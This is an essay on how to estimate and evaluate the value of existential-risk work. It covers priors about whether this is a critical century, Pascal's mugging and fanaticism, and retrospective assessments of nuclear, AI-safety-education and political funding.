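Toby Ord objected to the prior in a comment on the 2019 version. He argued that earlier centuries should get a higher probability than later ones, because human extinction, or one group permanently imposing its values on everyone, can happen only once. Ord used a rule from the mathematician Laplace, in which an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. He preferred to count lives instead of years, because so many of the people who have ever lived are alive now. That gives about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule.

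MacAskill replied that, under the same rule, the first human would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. The result also depends on when the count begins. If it begins with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, the rule gives this century a 22% chance.

Ord answered that he would use the rule mainly for events that prevent later ones, and being strong does not do that. He added that MacAskill's prior seems to leave almost no chance of extinction in the next century, whatever the evidence. This is a serious problem, because nobody should be able to rule out a nuclear or biological catastrophe just by imagining a large future population. But Ord's 5% is the chance that a decisive event happens, while MacAskill was asking whether people today have unusual influence over it, and they might be unable to prevent even a likely catastrophe.

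In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) argues that MacAskill changed the subject by assuming that humanity will last long enough to settle the galaxy. People who call this a critical time usually mean that humanity may not survive it. If we knew that humanity would go on to settle the galaxy, preventing extinction now wouldn't be urgent.

Mogensen instead leaves the size of the future uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

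$$0.1 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{7{,}700{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

This is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's one in 10¹⁸, but all of that probability comes from futures in which nobody is left to be more influential than we are. Preventing extinction has astronomical value only if a long future would follow, and anyone who expects that future still has to explain why people alive now have more influence than nearly everyone in it.

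Mogensen's criticism of the argument from past trends is stronger. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending. If investment means anything done for the sake of a distant payoff, preventing extinction for future generations is also an investment. The trend also covers only what direct spending can achieve. If the good done by investing has risen just as fast, there is no reason to prefer waiting. A donor who waits also loses everything if extinction comes first, a risk that MacAskill treats separately.

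### Being early, being at a critical time and being a critical person

If humanity has a long future, we are early in it, because only about 100 billion people have lived so far. Most of the improbability in Yudkowsky's 10⁻⁶⁸ comes from our being so early. But being early isn't enough to make anyone influential. Hunter-gatherers were earlier than we are, and they could do nothing about asteroids or pandemics.

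A critical time also requires a decision or danger that settles what happens for a very long time, and people who know enough to affect the outcome. Ord's argument is mostly about the danger, while MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge is mostly about what people know.

The 2010 dispute was about whether one particular person was critically important, whereas a critical time is critical for everyone alive. A commenter in that discussion noted that the argument for the importance of someone's work needs only one premise about that person, that their work contributes. The other premises are about the world, and if they are true, even a small contribution can matter a great deal.

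For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is critical, and a 1% chance that the AI safety field then makes the difference. Dividing the result among 1,100 people gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{1{,}100} \approx 0.9 \text{ microdooms each}$$

If we use MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1% instead of the 10%, each person averts 0.009 to 0.09 microdooms, equivalent to saving about 70 to 700 people alive today. The 1% is invented, and the results are averages, so the next recruit may achieve less. But a person can doubt both that this is a critical time and that they are important, and still expect their work to save many lives.

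### When the probability really is tiny

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than the certainty of a modest one. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous benefits. Someone who is certain to save 1,000 people might be offered a trade that multiplies the number of people by ten but lowers the probability of saving them by a hundredth of its current value, from 100% to 99%. This trade looks good, and so does the next, from 99% to 98.01%. After about 1,375 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in a million, and the number of people who might be saved has nearly 1,400 digits.

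Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade, since that gives up 1,000 certain lives for almost certain failure. They call it timid to stop at some point, since that rejects a tenfold gain because of a very small drop in probability. The only other option is to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher, defends fanaticism by arguing that rejecting it is worse. Anyone who rejects it must be extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability somewhere along such a chain, or give up other principles that seem just as secure. Under some alternatives to fanaticism, the right choice can depend on how well life went in an ancient civilization that nobody can now affect. These are real drawbacks, but many people will find them easier to accept than paying the mugger.

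*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, recommends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The leverage penalty is a more systematic version of this. The post concedes that it doesn't remove recklessness entirely, because the probabilities might fall too slowly to rule out every long shot, and new evidence might raise them again.

Others, such as the philosopher Bradley Monton, would ignore any probability below some threshold. One argument is that a long-run average means little to someone who will face a gamble only once and will almost certainly lose it. Ignoring tiny probabilities also matches how people behave, since people don't plan their day around the chance that a meteorite will hit them. A threshold justifies refusing the mugger if the probability that the mugger is telling the truth falls below it.

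Ignoring chances below a threshold works badly when many people contribute to one result. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers would lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. Together they would lower it by one in 2,000. If all of them ignore chances below one in a million, none of them does the work. They could apply the threshold to the group's total effect, but then each person's decision would depend on which group they count themselves in.

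### Comparing existential risk work with voting

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on causes such as existential risk is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people would call voting an example of Pascal's mugging.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose a million other people vote for one of two candidates, and the first candidate's final lead over the second is equally likely to be anything from minus ten to plus ten percentage points. There are about 100,000 possible leads. One more vote matters only if the others tie, and half the time its candidate would have won the tie anyway by coin toss, so its chance of deciding the result is about 1 in 200,000. With 150 million voters, it is about 1 in 30 million. If polls show a safe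 lead, the chance is far lower.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The AI safety field averts a catastrophe, NunoSempere's range | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 |
| One more person in AI safety averts it, logarithmic model | 1 in 60,000 |
| One more person, superforecasters' risk, 5% of it removed per doubling | 1 in 6 million |
| One more person, Hazem's inputs | 1 in 25 million |
| One vote decides an election, a million voters | 1 in 200,000 |
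| One vote decides an election, 150 million voters | 1 in 30 million |
| A random stranger has the mugger's powers, Yudkowsky | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |

On these estimates, one person's chance of averting a catastrophe through AI safety work is similar to a voter's chance of deciding an election, and billions of times larger than the mugger's chance of being honest. Someone who ignores any probability below one in a million would have to reject both Hazem's case for a research career and the case for voting to change the result of a large national election. Yudkowsky regrets that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any proposal with high stakes, because high stakes don't imply a low probability.

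The evidence for the voting estimate is much better, though. Officials count every vote, each vote has the same weight, and past elections show how often the result is close. A voter also knows which candidate the vote will help. Researchers have no such record and can't be sure that their work helps. Unlike the voter's 1 in 30 million, the researcher's 1 in 25 million could therefore be far too high, or have the wrong sign because the work does harm.

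Some arguments for existential risk work do rely on probabilities as small as the mugger's. Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future lives makes it worthwhile to cut the risk by even one part in 10²⁰, which is over a hundred billion times smaller than one voter's chance in the larger election. A donor who relies on that estimate has to accept fanaticism or something close to it. A donor who believes that a career averts even 0.04 microdooms does not need Bostrom's number, because such a career already saves, in expectation, about 320 people alive today.

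## What evaluations after the fact have found

When a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of who prevented it. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, and a disarmament programme either halves that risk or has no effect. The chance of getting through 20 years without a war is 90% if the programme works and 82% if it doesn't. Someone who initially gives the programme a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 53% after 20 years without a war.

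The arms control specialist Michael Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, counts every year without a terrible outcome as a success for funders of work on nuclear danger. That work may well have helped, but on these assumptions a single such year is only 0.5% more likely if it did.

Evaluators therefore have to measure something closer to the work itself. In the essay that collects prices for a basis point, NunoSempere also rates ten ways of judging a project:

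| Method | Feasible? | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Impossible | No |
| Shapley values | Even more impossible | No |
| Natural experiments | Unlikely | No |
| Estimating the risk removed | With effort | Maybe |
| Asking people for relative values | Yes | Maybe |
| Estimating intermediate outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Sanity checks and thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Using other funders as a benchmark | Yes | Not really |
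| Expert intuition | Yes | In moderation |
| Scoring projects on a checklist | Yes | No |

A randomized trial on the final outcome would require several copies of the world to try different strategies in. Trials on nearer outcomes are possible in principle. For example, a lobbying group could choose at random which states to work in, then compare how many safety laws passed in those states and in the others. But most projects have too few cases for this, and few organizations have tried it.

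NunoSempere is also wary of relying on other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund spends only about an hour on each grant. If funders all defer to each other, a good project can go unfunded because each assumes the others know something bad about it.

Counting intermediate outputs, such as papers or new laws, is a useful measure only if more of them means less risk. A count of newly discovered viruses would have made DEEP VZN look successful, although Esvelt objected that those discoveries could help attackers. The evaluations examined here cover nuclear policy, AI safety and an election. They include no biosecurity programme and no data on the later careers of people trained by programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

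### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme

The MacArthur Foundation awarded $100.8 million in 228 grants between 2014 and 2020 through a programme called Nuclear Challenges. It wanted countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear bombs, and to eliminate their stocks. It hoped for a more stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and norms that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025, and for countries to be committed to a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

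The foundation hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) interviewed grantees, officials and other experts for *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, and surveyed grantees and other funders. They also analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear issues, and used data on stocks of nuclear material. They had no comparison group, and they acknowledged that the grants' contribution was hard to isolate.

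Results were better the closer they were to the grantees' own work. Grantees produced many credible proposals, some of which reached senior congressional staff, and helped keep talks going between rival countries. They also contributed to a few government decisions, such as closing a plutonium facility in South Carolina and funding research on whether US Navy submarines could run on less enriched uranium.

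Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from the programme's progress to its larger goals, which looked out of reach. A proposed global treaty to stop producing the materials had stalled, and a proposed moratorium in Latin America never reached formal negotiations. The number of nuclear-armed countries had not risen, but the evaluators found it hard to link this to the grants. They judged the nuclear regime considerably weaker than when the programme began. The United States had withdrawn from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Treaty on Open Skies and the nuclear agreement with Iran.

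This was a forecast, since the deadlines were still five and ten years away. It also compared the programme with its own ambitions, not with what would have happened without it. By that standard, a grant that slowed the collapse of a treaty would fail even though the treaty would have collapsed faster without it. Gienapp and colleagues called much of the progress "palliative" because it limited the damage without reversing it.

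These outputs are only distantly connected to reducing existential risk. Extinction would probably require a war between countries that already have large arsenals. Disposing of spare plutonium may make theft less likely, but it does little to prevent such a war. Keeping American and Russian experts in contact is more relevant, but nobody measured whether it made war less likely.

Spending $100.8 million on bednets would save about 25,000 people. To save as many of the people alive today, the programme would have to avert about three microdooms, or 0.4% of the extinction risk that superforecasters attributed to nuclear weapons in 2022. It would need to avert less if it also prevented smaller wars. Interviews and surveys can't distinguish a 0.4% reduction from no reduction, or from a small increase. So the programme could have missed both its goals and still been a better use of money than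 bednets.

At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field after a final $30 million in grants. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* gives the reason that the foundation could not see a path to its goal.

Grantees objected. In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* (2021), its director called it puzzling that the board had not changed its goals and strategy instead. The association had a stake in the decision, since it was receiving $400,000 from the foundation, a quarter of its annual budget. But in its own account of the evaluation, the foundation warns readers not to apply the findings to the wider nuclear field, which supports the objection. Evidence that one strategy won't meet its deadline is a reason to change that strategy, but only weak evidence that nuclear work in general is a bad investment.

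Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on the same problems, called the exit "a big blow" and thought it was time to invest more. A forum writer who wanted others to fund nuclear work believed the foundation had left because of internal politics and changing priorities, rather than the results of its grants. The same writer noted that the foundation had earlier supported work that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. If a single success like that accounts for most of the good done by decades of grants, six years without one is only weak evidence against the grants.

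ORS Impact also helped to evaluate the final $30 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* lists successes that are even less directly related to the risk of war, such as grantees improving their diversity practices or finding new funding. The foundation also reports that the programme ended when nuclear risks were heightened.

### Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

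A fund that makes many small grants can at least count how many went well. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least about two years earlier. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | 22% |
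| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | 36% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, but if the first two rows of his table count as successes, the rate is 48% by number of grants and about 40% by money. If all six grants with very little information had also succeeded, the rate by number would be 74%.

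The unknown grants matter because Sempere relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two forums. At first he was inclined to treat finding nothing as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of the individual judgements private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person it was about, so outsiders can't check them.

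The categories compare each grant with what Sempere expected of it and don't measure how much good it did, so a grant can meet expectations without having any effect on existential risk. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow "as successful as expected", mainly because its organizer reported that the money had kept the centre open until it could support itself. He thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier.

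A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, was "more successful than expected". His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere noted that the grant's value probably depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society more broadly, none of which he could measure.

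A success rate is also a poor measure of a fund if a few grants do most of the good. If one of the 23 grants was 100 times as valuable as each of the others, it provided about 80% of the total value, and the fund would have done very well even if every other grant had failed. Sempere found the results disappointing but thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. In his later essay, he cited unpublished research and wrote that he didn't think the fund's record was great.

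People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better. This is his most useful finding for a funder, who can check applicants' past work in advance. But the sample was so small that the pattern could be chance, and a fund that supported only these people would miss anyone who couldn't afford to start without pay.

### Training new researchers

NunoSempere suggests using MATS as a benchmark for other projects. He expects it to be at least as cost-effective as the AI safety community's average because it selects talented people and mentors them well. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns selection and mentoring rather than what fellows later achieve.

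The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses models to compare a prize competition, a workshop and a social event for machine learning professionals. It measures their benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which give more weight to better research. The results can help organizers plan, but they rest on modeled assumptions about how the events affect research and don't independently test those assumptions.

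The estimated cost of each career a programme creates can depend heavily on whether there is a comparison group. Suppose a programme spends $5 million on 100 fellows, and 60 of them are working on AI safety two years later. Dividing the cost by 60 gives about $83,000 per career. But if 45 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also found such work, the programme created only 15 extra careers, at about $330,000 each.

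The programme would probably need several years of data to detect a difference between people on either side of the cutoff. With only 20 people on each side, a gap of 15 percentage points is no larger than the typical random error. With 100 on each side, the typical error is smaller, and the same gap is about twice its size. NunoSempere suggests combining several cohorts for this reason, though he thinks suitable natural experiments are unlikely.

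Even a careful comparison would measure fellows' careers, not how much those careers reduce existential risk. It might also miss most of the benefit if one exceptional fellow reduces the risk more than all the others combined, because it would count that person as one career.

### Minutes of video per dollar

In 2025, Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare projects in the way that GiveWell compares charities. Both were involved in making grants through Manifund, which had funded AI safety videos. They began with videos because the data were easiest to get. For each channel, they calculated

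$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

and divided by the cost.

The three *Q* terms are quality ratings. *Q<sub>a</sub>* measures the importance of the audience. It is 1 for a random sample of humanity and could be as high as a billion if the only viewer was the US president. *Q<sub>f</sub>* measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Miles. *Q<sub>m</sub>* measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. It runs from −1 to 1, so a video calling for AI to advance as fast as possible could have a negative score.

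Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, while advertisements on YouTube produced about eight minutes, a figure that includes no quality rating and leaves out the cost of making a video. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had cost about $1 million over ten years and that people had watched about 32 million minutes, or 32 minutes per dollar before adjustment. That is four times the figure for advertisements. The rest of the channel's advantage comes mostly from rating his audience as 12 times as important as average people.

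Miles's audience got this rating partly because people usually named him first when asked about AI safety video makers. A few said they had careers in the field at least partly because of him. Such careers are a more direct sign of reduced risk than minutes watched, but nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

Revenue also affects the scores. Chen and Abramovitch estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution had cost $750,000 and earned $500,000. They subtracted the revenue from the cost, which triples the podcast's minutes per dollar. This makes sense for a donor who has to cover only the remaining costs, but a channel can then improve its score by finding a sponsor, without having any more effect on its viewers.

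A creator listed in the study replied that it had undercounted viewing of their short videos about tenfold and overstated their costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000. With these corrections, their score rose from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. The creator also pointed out that the study had credited another podcast with the 17 million views of its host channel, when the podcast itself had about one million. All these errors concern views and costs, which are much easier to measure than a video's effect on beliefs.

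*Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A short video that persuades ten people to change careers could score lower than a long one that people leave running in the background. Chen and Abramovitch also noted that they had measured average, not marginal, effects. They didn't want their results to cause large changes in funding.

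### A campaign for Congress

In October 2025, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced that he was running for the US House of Representatives. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report serious incidents. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, called Bores's campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered and planned to give the legal maximum of $7,000.

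Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. He estimated that another $85,000 on the first day would raise this by one percentage point, using these inputs:

- the chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes: 1.6%
- the cost of gaining one more vote through advertising: $300
- the value of a dollar on the first day, compared with a dollar in 2026: 2.5 times
- the reduction because more donations might provoke more spending against him: 10%

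If every losing margin below 1,000 is equally likely, one more vote has a 0.0016% chance of changing the winner. Raising the chance of victory by one percentage point then takes 625 votes, which cost $187,500 in 2026. Dividing by 2.5 gives $75,000, and the 10% adjustment raises that to about $83,000. Early money is worth more in this estimate because a strong start attracts endorsements.

Neyman then estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk. He thought wise decisions by the US government, as opposed to unwise ones, would lower the risk by five percentage points. He attributed 10% of the government's influence to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office:

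$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 \times 2 = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

That is two basis points, or 200 microdooms. At $85,000 per percentage point of the chance of winning, a certain victory would cost $8.5 million, or about $4.25 million per basis point, which is below NunoSempere's floor of $5.4 million. Counting only people alive today, the campaign would save a life for about $5, making it about 750 times as cost-effective as bednets.

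Polls, spending and election results provide evidence about the first half of this calculation. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, set out to check Neyman's work and called for more people to check each other's estimates. The second half multiplies four guesses, as Salamon's estimate did. The 2% is especially uncertain, and it should describe the difference between Bores and whoever would win in his place.

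Neyman also compared the campaign with other uses of $8.5 million. He guessed that the money could create about ten careers in AI governance, and that they would probably do substantially less good than having Bores in Congress, though maybe by less than a factor of ten. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, but it still depends on one person's judgement of how much good a seat in Congress does.

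The RAISE Act became law in December. In April, Neyman (2026) revisited the case in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He wrote in a comment that he now thought it more likely that a small number of votes would decide the race.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June. Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) gives him 34% of the vote and the winner, Micah Lasher, about 39.1%. The governor and the retiring congressman supported Lasher. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent about $27 million on the race, and many of their advertisements attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI.

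The loss is weak evidence against Neyman's forecast. A loss was 80% likely if he was right and 95% likely if Bores had only a 5% chance of winning. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give Neyman's forecast a 46% chance of being right, down from 50%. The margin was too large for any single donor to have changed the winner. By Neyman's figures, $7,000 buys about 23 votes in 2026, or the equivalent of 58 if given on the first day, while a gap of five percentage points is at least 1,000 votes if at least 20,000 people voted. But donors couldn't have known the margin in advance, so it doesn't show that giving was a mistake.

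The result provides no evidence about the second half of the calculation, because Bores never took office. Even if he had won, it would have taken years to test much of it, and nobody could have observed a change of one in 5,000 in the probability of an existential catastrophe.

The campaign may also have had effects that the estimate left out. Neyman had hoped that a victory over well-funded opponents would encourage other legislators to regulate AI. A defeat after $27 million of spending could discourage them, but 34% of the vote in a crowded race might show them that the issue attracts support. Interviews with legislators could suggest which effect was larger.

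Donors could test the first half of such estimates by recording forecasts for many races. If they gave each of 50 candidates a 20% chance of winning and the forecasts were accurate, about ten should win. If the races were also independent, the chance that four or fewer would win is about 2%. Neyman expected opportunities as exciting as this one only about once every couple of years, so donors would have to include many ordinary races to get an answer within their lifetimes.
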